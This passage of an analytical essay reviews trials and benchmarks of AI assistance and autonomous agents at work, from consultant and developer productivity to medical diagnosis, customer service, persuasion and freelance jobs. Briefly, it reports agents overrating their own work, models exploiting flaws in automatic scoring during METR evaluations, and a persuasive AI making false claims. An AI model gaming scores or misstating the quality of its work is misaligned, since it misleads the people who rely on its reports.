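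*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports a 2023 randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where some of the researchers work, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more subtasks on a product-innovation exercise, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 per cent higher.

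The researchers designed a second exercise to be beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants had to answer a brand strategy question using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained clues that changed the meaning of the figures. Without AI, 84.5 per cent got the right answer, compared with 70.6 per cent of those who used GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who used GPT-4 and had the lesson in prompting. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the clues in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

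Those consultants supplied the human input that the middle version relies on, since they directed the work and were free to reject the result. They were also good at the task without help. Human direction therefore does not guarantee good output, and here they would have done better without the AI. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the experiment does not show what AI gets wrong today. It also found that people could not tell from a polished answer that the AI had failed, and that problem is harder to fix with better models.

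### Faster by feeling, slower by the clock

The best-known result against AI assistance comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each and strict standards for new contributions. The developers listed 246 real bugs and features they wanted to work on, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. METR paid them 150 dollars an hour.

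When AI was allowed, the developers could use any product or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. Measuring time avoids a weakness of studies that count lines or batches of code, because AI can increase those counts without getting more done.

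| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI thus took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken 48. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the trial gives good evidence that AI did not save time but only a rough idea of how much time it added. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

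People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment guessed that it had made them 35 per cent more productive, well below the measured gain. Subtracting a fixed amount from people's estimates therefore won't correct them. One possible reason the developers in the METR trial misjudged their speed is that AI made the work easier without making it shorter. Some of them said that it took less effort, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that they were trading speed for ease.

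Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output or showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. If each request is an independent attempt, as in the chaining model, they had to prompt and review more than twice, on average, for each suggestion they kept. Most also reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

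Becker and colleagues checked 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The last is a problem of specification, since a developer with five years on a project can often make a change in less time than it takes to explain it. Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

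Despite the slowdown, AI could do part of this kind of work by itself. In separate preliminary tests, METR ran agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no developer involved, on tasks from several of the same projects. The agents often got the core of the change right but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the projects required. A maintainer could not have accepted that work without repairs, which fits the middle version for these projects and that model.

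### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI that included coding agents such as Claude Code. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had shortened tasks by 18 per cent for the returning developers (confidence interval: 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer). METR called the data an unreliable signal and thinks AI probably saved more time than these figures show.

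The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the experiment because random assignment would have barred them from using it on half their tasks. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has five tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to nine hours each and the fifth to one hour, so the total falls from 50 hours to 37, a saving of 26 per cent. If the developer keeps the fifth task out of the trial, the researchers see a saving of only 10 per cent.

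METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people. Some developers now ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. This problem will grow as AI becomes more autonomous. When a person steers constantly, a task takes about as much human time as total time, but an agent may run for three hours and need only ten minutes of a person's attention.

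The refusals are evidence that people find AI useful, since they turned down paid work rather than do half of it without AI. They may still be wrong about how much time it saves, because most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down.

In programming studies, the productivity gains from AI depend heavily on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity published between 2022 and 2025, ten of them randomised. It expressed gains in standard deviations, which measure how much programmers or projects ordinarily differ. The average gain was 0.33, usually considered small to moderate. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero.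 Results also vary so much between studies that, if the true effects follow a bell curve, AI would reduce productivity in about a quarter of settings.

Maier and colleagues also found that the average stayed about the same as they added newer studies, and suggest that better models may not be what drives the gains. That inference is weak because they used a running average of all the studies published so far, which one strong result from a new model moves only a little. The literature also stops in 2025, before most researchers could have tested the agents from late that year. The difference between laboratory and real-project results is more convincing, and is to be expected if specification and integration take up much of the time that AI saves on writing code.

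### Does the gain depend on the user's judgement?

In the writing, support and consulting studies, weaker performers gained most from AI, although people with good judgement should gain more if AI is a tool. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a trial among small businesses in Kenya. Half of the 640 entrepreneurs received a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, and the other half received a written business guide. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80 per cent of the participants had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

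The researchers detected no average effect on revenue and profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial lost nearly 10 per cent compared with similar people who had no adviser, while those above the median may have gained more than 15 per cent. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar answers, about two dozen suggestions each on average, but they carried out different suggestions. The weaker group tended to choose generic advice, such as cutting prices and buying advertising, which can lose money in the wrong business. The stronger group picked changes that suited their own situation, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

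In this experiment, the value of AI output depended on the person using it, since the same list of ideas could make money for one owner and lose it for another. The reason is less certain, because Otis and colleagues sorted people by past results and not by a test of judgement. Owners of stronger businesses may also have had more cash to act on good advice. Still, the contrast with the writing experiment makes sense, because the quality of a press release depends only on its text, whereas business advice has no effect until somebody chooses some of it and acts. The result also conflicts with Ide and Talamàs's model, in which an AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable most.

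Skilled workers can also do worse with AI, as a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for Alibaba, tested an assistant built on the company's own Qwen models for four weeks in January and February 2024. The trial covered 5,940 customer-service workers, all in their first year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each chat, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Workers with access identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster and finished chats 1.1 per cent faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem just as often, probably because Alibaba's refund and exchange rules had not changed.

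These averages are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and partly because the averages combine opposite effects. Ratings rose by 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings and fell by 0.28 among the top fifth. More of the top group's customers also returned with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these workers' routines. Workers handle several chats at once, and with the assistant the top group spent longer in other chats and took 9 per cent longer to reply. The top group did not rely on the AI more than others, using it about half as often as the lowest-rated group, and its diagnoses were no less accurate for them.

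The size of these differences calls for some caution. Unusually low or high ratings in one month tend to move back toward the average in the next, even if nothing changes. Comparing similar workers with and without AI should remove this drift. But the ratings of the lowest group with access to AI rose by a total of 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect. This implies that similar workers without AI barely improved, although some recovery would be expected. The explanation about routines also rests partly on estimates that only just differ from zero.

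Where people use AI may matter more than how well they use it on a given task. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) gave 515 fast-growing startups the same AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of other companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general entrepreneurship workshops. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), a registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, gives September 2025 as the start, so the models were far newer than those used in Kenya.

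The startups that saw the cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the others, and they sought 39.5 per cent less outside capital without wanting more staff. The largest revenue gains came in the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup probably gained much less than the average.

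Since both groups had the same AI, the extra revenue came from people deciding where to use it. This kind of human direction can happen just once, before the work starts. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services startup in the trial that rebuilt its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection as a sequence of AI modules. Choosing to do that is a valuable decision, but the revenue figures are consistent with a founder then checking every invoice or none of them.

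## Experiments that compare AI alone, people alone, and the two together

Some experiments measure how well people do a task alone, how well they do it with AI, and how well the AI does it when nobody edits the result. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two had done better alone.

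On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results. The combinations did beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

The results depended heavily on whether the AI or people performed better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone where the AI was stronger, but the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were stronger. In one set of experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people managed 55 per cent, and people with AI reached 69 per cent. On a bird-identification task, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. A person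 made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Creating content was a partial exception. On tasks such as writing text or making images, people and AI together did 0.19 better than the better of the two alone, while on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options they did 0.27 worse. The gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was clear. Only about a tenth of the measurements came from creative tasks.

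The standard of comparison is demanding because nobody knows which performer is better until both have been scored. Luck also raises the standard. If two equally good performers are each measured on 50 cases, the higher score is on average about 0.08 standard deviations above their true level. That could explain part of the 0.23, but probably not all of it.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor limited to generative AI, found much the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, while the researchers wrote the rules in advance and checked 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955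 measurements came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show what the person contributed.

In the 2024 results, people who were stronger than the AI improved by a wide margin when they used it, but this did not clearly recur. Combinations did better when the person and the AI took separate parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis to test. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so the analysis lags behind the models.

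### Doctors with AI, and AI without doctors

Diagnosis suits this design because researchers can score the answers. When Goh and colleagues gave doctors written cases, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning.

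One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to prompt the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a version of GPT-4 built to need no skill in prompting. Doctors pasted in the case, and the AI gave its own assessment, compared it with theirs and discussed the differences. The 70 doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when it gave a second opinion and 75 per cent with conventional resources. AI alone scored 87 per cent according to the main results and 90 per cent according to the abstract. Its score is based on only 30 answers and does not differ significantly from the doctors' scores with AI. The better design brought the doctors' scores close to the AI's, but they spent between ten and twelve minutes on each case without measurably improving on its first answer.

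A trial with a newer model found a larger gap between AI alone and doctors using AI. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult kidney cases. The correct diagnosis was among their top three answers 37.2 per cent of the time without AI and 57.5 per cent after they saw suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 per cent. The doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. They changed a right answer to a wrong one because of a mistaken suggestion only once.

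These trials are evidence against the middle version of the claim. On the written cases, the AI's answers, which nobody corrected, scored at least as well as those of doctors who had the AI's help.

Evidence from actual patient screening is more mixed. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Radiologists stayed involved, and the trial had no AI-only group. In another trial, an autonomous system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its readings. It caught 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease.

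### Supervising an AI agent at Alibaba

In the customer-support trials of AI assistants, a worker sent every message. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which Alibaba let an agent hold the conversation and asked workers to supervise it. One of the researchers works for Alibaba. The data cover 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats on the company's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. From 15 August, about half the workers, chosen at random, had the agent, and the others handled everything themselves.

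Software sorted the chats, and only standard problems, 5.8 per cent of the total, were suitable for the agent. Each of the agent's chats had a supervising worker who could watch and take over at any time. Since workers could not watch everything, monitoring software also passed them chats when a question was beyond the agent's abilities or a customer seemed frustrated.

On the standard problems, chats became about 15 per cent shorter with the agent, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were not significantly more likely to come back about the same problem within seven days, although repeat contacts rose significantly when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

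Wang and colleagues then took the 11,069 chats that the agent had started, grouped them by how they went, and matched each with a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled from the beginning. They analysed the logarithm of chat length and report the coefficients as percentages, which is very inaccurate for large changes. The table shows the coefficients converted to actual percentage changes.

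| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Agent finished without a takeover | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

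Workers salvaged the chats that had technical failures, though this took extra time. They had much less success with frustrated customers and seem to have tried less hard with them. After taking over one of these chats, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten in other takeovers, and they asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions. The software usually flagged frustration late in the conversation, when workers could do little to save it. Workers also earned the same for one of these chats whether or not they took it over, so they had little reason to step in early.

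These comparisons are weaker than the trial as a whole, because Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not how chats went wrong. The second row covers only angry customers, who would probably give any worker a low rating, while the matched chats include customers in every mood. Some of the 0.93 drop may therefore not be due to the rescue. The same problem makes the agent look better in the last row, since the chats it finished were probably the easier ones.

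Even so, the last row is hard to reconcile with the middle version. In about a third of its chats, the agent resolved the customer's problem without anyone taking over, in roughly half the time a worker would have taken and apparently just as well. Customers still liked it less, which Wang and colleagues attributed to how it communicated.

The supervisors did slightly better on the chats they kept for themselves, which were 1.8 per cent shorter and rated 0.09 points higher. They switched away from those chats less often. Across all chats, length fell by about 3 per cent and ratings did not clearly change. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

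### Interviews and arguments without a person

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI that interviewed applicants by voice for the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions. The applicants were seeking entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, the AI or a choice between them, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 assigned directly to a human or the AI.

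The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, with required questions and room for follow-ups. In every group, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standard test and decided whether to make an offer, so the AI replaced a person only in the interview step.

Applicants interviewed by AI received job offers in 9.73 per cent of cases, compared with 8.70 per cent for those interviewed by a person. They were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to be in it a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that PSG's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do the same or worse. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

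Recruiters scored AI-led interviews higher than those they had conducted themselves, probably because the AI was more consistent than the many recruiters, who asked the same questions with varying care. It is less likely that recruiters were more generous to applicants they had not met. Lower standards would normally let in people who leave sooner, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 per cent more likely to be employed after a month. Technical trouble affected 7 per cent of the AI's interviews, and 5 per cent of applicants ended the call because they would not talk to an AI. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, thinks current voice AI suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

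Unlike the interview trial, the persuasion experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had no person reviewing the result. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 competitive debaters did, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a leading world or regional contest. The debaters had chosen the issues, had three weeks to prepare, and could earn cash bonuses for doing well. Coaching that let them practise against the AI narrowed but did not close the gap.

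The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders became undetectable.

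The AI replied in under a second, so nobody can have read its messages before they went out. If the goal is donations, it clearly produced value without human direction or correction. But a charity that also cares about honesty would have a problem, because listeners could hardly tell false claims from true ones, and the false ones were about as persuasive. An output can therefore succeed by its user's measure and still need someone to check it.

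### Why a human checker can fail to help

People who check AI output may accept it when it is wrong, as many of the Boston consultants did when GPT-4 was wrong about a brand's prospects. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and one in which doctors trained in the use of AI were still misled. Checkers may also reject good output, as the kidney doctors did in 93 of those 178 cases. Telling people to be more sceptical reduces the first mistake but increases the second, so they need some idea of how good the AI is at a task to know how much to trust it.

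People can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to assess each case before considering the doctor's answer. But when doctors submitted their answers along with the case, the transcripts suggest that the AI drew on them anyway, which would make it less useful as a check on the doctor's judgment.

Regular use of AI may also make the people who check its work worse at their job. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI. After adoption, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no control group, so other changes could account for the drop.

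*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a worker who has limited time and decides how much to spend on each project. When the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less time on each project, completes more projects and produces more overall. A worker who overrates the AI spends too little time on each project, so total output can fall even though the AI is better.

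In an invented example, a worker has 400 minutes to produce reports with AI. A report on which the worker spends t minutes turns out well with probability 1 − k/t, where a smaller k means a better AI. Spending 2k minutes on each report gives the highest expected number of good reports.

| AI | What the worker believes | Minutes per report | Reports | Good reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, k = 10 | k = 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
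| New, k = 8 | k = 8 | 16 | 25 | 12.5 |
| New, k = 8 | k = 5 | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| New, k = 8 | k = 10 | 20 | 20 | 12 |

With the better AI, the overconfident worker produces twice as many reports as before but fewer good ones. The worker who still thinks the AI is as weak as the old one loses very little. Qi and Wang find the same asymmetry in their model, and it matches Lijo's result that overrating an AI does more harm than underrating it. The model is theoretical, and its paradox depends on the worker not noticing the bad reports. A worker whose clients sent back four reports in five would soon start checking again, but might not if the mistakes surfaced a year later.

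### The experimenters' share of the work

Defenders of human direction can reasonably reply that the researchers had already done much of the directing when they designed these tasks. The written medical cases presented the relevant facts, already selected and ordered, and each had a single diagnosis. In a clinic, somebody has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which complaints matter, which is why Bentegeac and colleagues say their result cannot justify replacing doctors. Alibaba's agent received only problems that fitted standard procedures. PSG's recruiters gave the AI a guide to follow. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI what to argue for and which strategy to use, and paid people to listen.

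The choice of tasks also biases the results. An experiment can test AI alone only on tasks that AI can do without help, so these collections of experiments leave out work that neither a person nor an AI could do separately. Vaccaro and colleagues made this point about their 2024 analysis, in which about 85 per cent of the measurements came from tasks that involved choosing among fixed options.

But the reply supports the claim less than it seems to. The doctors, debaters and canvassers worked on the same tasks as the AI, with the facts or the issues laid out for them too, so the specification cannot explain why the AI did better. Specifying the task also takes little work per job when one set of instructions serves many jobs. The AI held 1,528 of the fundraising conversations using a single strategy that the researchers had chosen beforehand. The human contribution there was large, but people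 made all of it before the conversations began, which fits the weak version of the claim and contradicts the middle one.

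## Tests of AI agents on whole paid jobs and long tasks

Much paid work takes days and produces files that a client will use, such as floor plans or a finished video, whereas a diagnosis or a fundraising chat takes minutes and produces a single answer or decision. Several groups of researchers now test agents on whole jobs of this longer kind. They give the agent a written brief and the files it needs, let it work without help or correction, and judge what it delivers.

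### Freelance projects, from brief to delivery

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index mostly from jobs that freelancers had already done for paying clients (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the marketplace Upwork, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and cut 550 projects down to 240. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one project, the task is to produce a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project and charged an average of $633. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

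Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and with the brief. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the job they ordered. A mark of 1 means the client would not accept it, 2 means the work is as good as the professional's, and 3 means it is better. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects marked 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but these did not capture what a client would want, because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

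The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every delivery fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3 per cent of deliveries at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves.

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six of 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Those six were cheap ones, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Later scores come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard as it stood in July 2026.

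| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5 therefore succeeded on about 38 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher figure, 16.1 per cent, because evaluators had judged only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The July scores do not cover later models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

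Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, software and money. The agents of 2025 had a budget of $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), one hour. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents and scored only 3.75 per cent, so better models must account for a good part of the rise.

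The newer set-up adds a second agent, a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. A machine therefore does this steering and verification, in a loop that people designed once for all 240 projects.

### How the failures look

The agents tested in 2025 did best at editing audio, making logos and advertising images, writing reports, collecting data from websites, and coding interactive charts. They could separate a singer's voice from the music or make sound effects for a retro video game. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators wrote for rejecting work in about 400 evaluations, and a delivery could have several faults. Poor quality affected 45.6 per cent of deliveries, missing or unfinished parts 35.7 per cent, corrupt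 or unusable files 17.6 per cent, and inconsistencies between files 14.8 per cent. One agent sent an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next.

Newer failures can be harder to spot than an eight-second video. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models, but close inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety would not have accepted any of the three Fable 5 deliveries it shows as examples.

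### What a 16 per cent success rate is worth to a buyer

If the furniture maker sends 100 design jobs to an agent with an automation rate of 16 per cent, 16 will come back fit to use. Somebody has to check all 100 to find them, and the quality of the accepted work then depends mostly on that person.

| Bad deliveries the checker catches | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Bad share of accepted work |
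|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 in 10 | 16 | 8.4 | 34% |
| Half | 16 | 42 | 72% |
| None | 16 | 84 | 84% |

Even with a checker who catches nine failures in ten, a third of the work the firm uses is bad. If 74 of the 100 jobs had come back good, the same checker would have let through fewer than three bad ones, about 3 per cent of the accepted work.

Checking every delivery may still be worthwhile. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes per delivery on average. At that speed, 100 checks take 19 hours, or about 71 minutes for each usable project, far less than the professionals needed. But those evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare against, which a buyer who needs the agent would not have.

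If a person does the job whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first saves an average of 16 per cent of the person's fee, which is $101 on a $633 project and $32 on a $200 one. Running the agent and checking its work must together cost less than that to save money overall. In the July test, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, although it didn't reach the limit on most of them. The average saving is also smaller if the agent succeeds mainly on cheap jobs, as Manus did.

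Automated checking does not solve this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models until its average pass rate matched that of human evaluators. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's deliveries when people passed 8.3 per cent, and 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's when people passed 6.3 per cent. Even if the judge passed all the work that people passed, more than half of the deliveries it passed were ones people had failed. Catching the fake bathroom picture requires opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry, and agents are still weak at using 3D software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, which helps researchers but not a buyer deciding whether to accept one delivery.

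### Time horizons

METR, whose developer trial found that early-2025 AI slowed experienced programmers down, measures unaided agents by their time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the time people needed, and the 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50 per cent success rate.

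The horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, which usage records would show. Agents often finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person. The people METR timed knew nothing about the projects beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or an outside contractor two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need much less time.

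The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. They used new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

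For somebody who must rely on the result, a 50 per cent success rate is a poor guarantee. A simple version of the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 27 hours and k at 1, an illustrative value, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, 95 per cent of those that take about 85 minutes, and 99 per cent of those that take 16 minutes. METR publishes 80 per cent horizons too, but not 99 per cent ones, because measuring them would take a great many very short tasks.

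GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chances differ from task to task. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group, so GPT-5 could complete no more than about two thirds of the tasks, however many attempts it made. This weakens the chaining model's assumption that each retry has a fresh chance of success. However, a firm that gives an agent the same kind of task every week can learn whether the agent always succeeds at it.

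METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Some models also exploit flaws in the automatic scoring. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs that looked like cheating.

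A client also wants more than a passing score. In follow-up work to its time-horizon paper, METR found that agents score substantially lower when METR judges their work as a whole than when software scores it. Separately from the developer trial, METR ran agents unaided on tasks from the trial's projects, and they wrote code that maintainers would have had to repair. Those tests used a model from early 2025, but the reason for the gap applies to other models too, since automatic tests check only what somebody thought to test.

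The Remote Labor Index gives a further reason not to treat the horizon as a general measure of how much work an agent can take over. Agents' success on its projects did not fall as the professionals' hours rose. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they finish some art and coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. The time a task takes a person is a fair guide to its difficulty for an agent in software, where METR gets most of its tasks, but a poor guide across freelance work in general.

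### Who wrote the brief?

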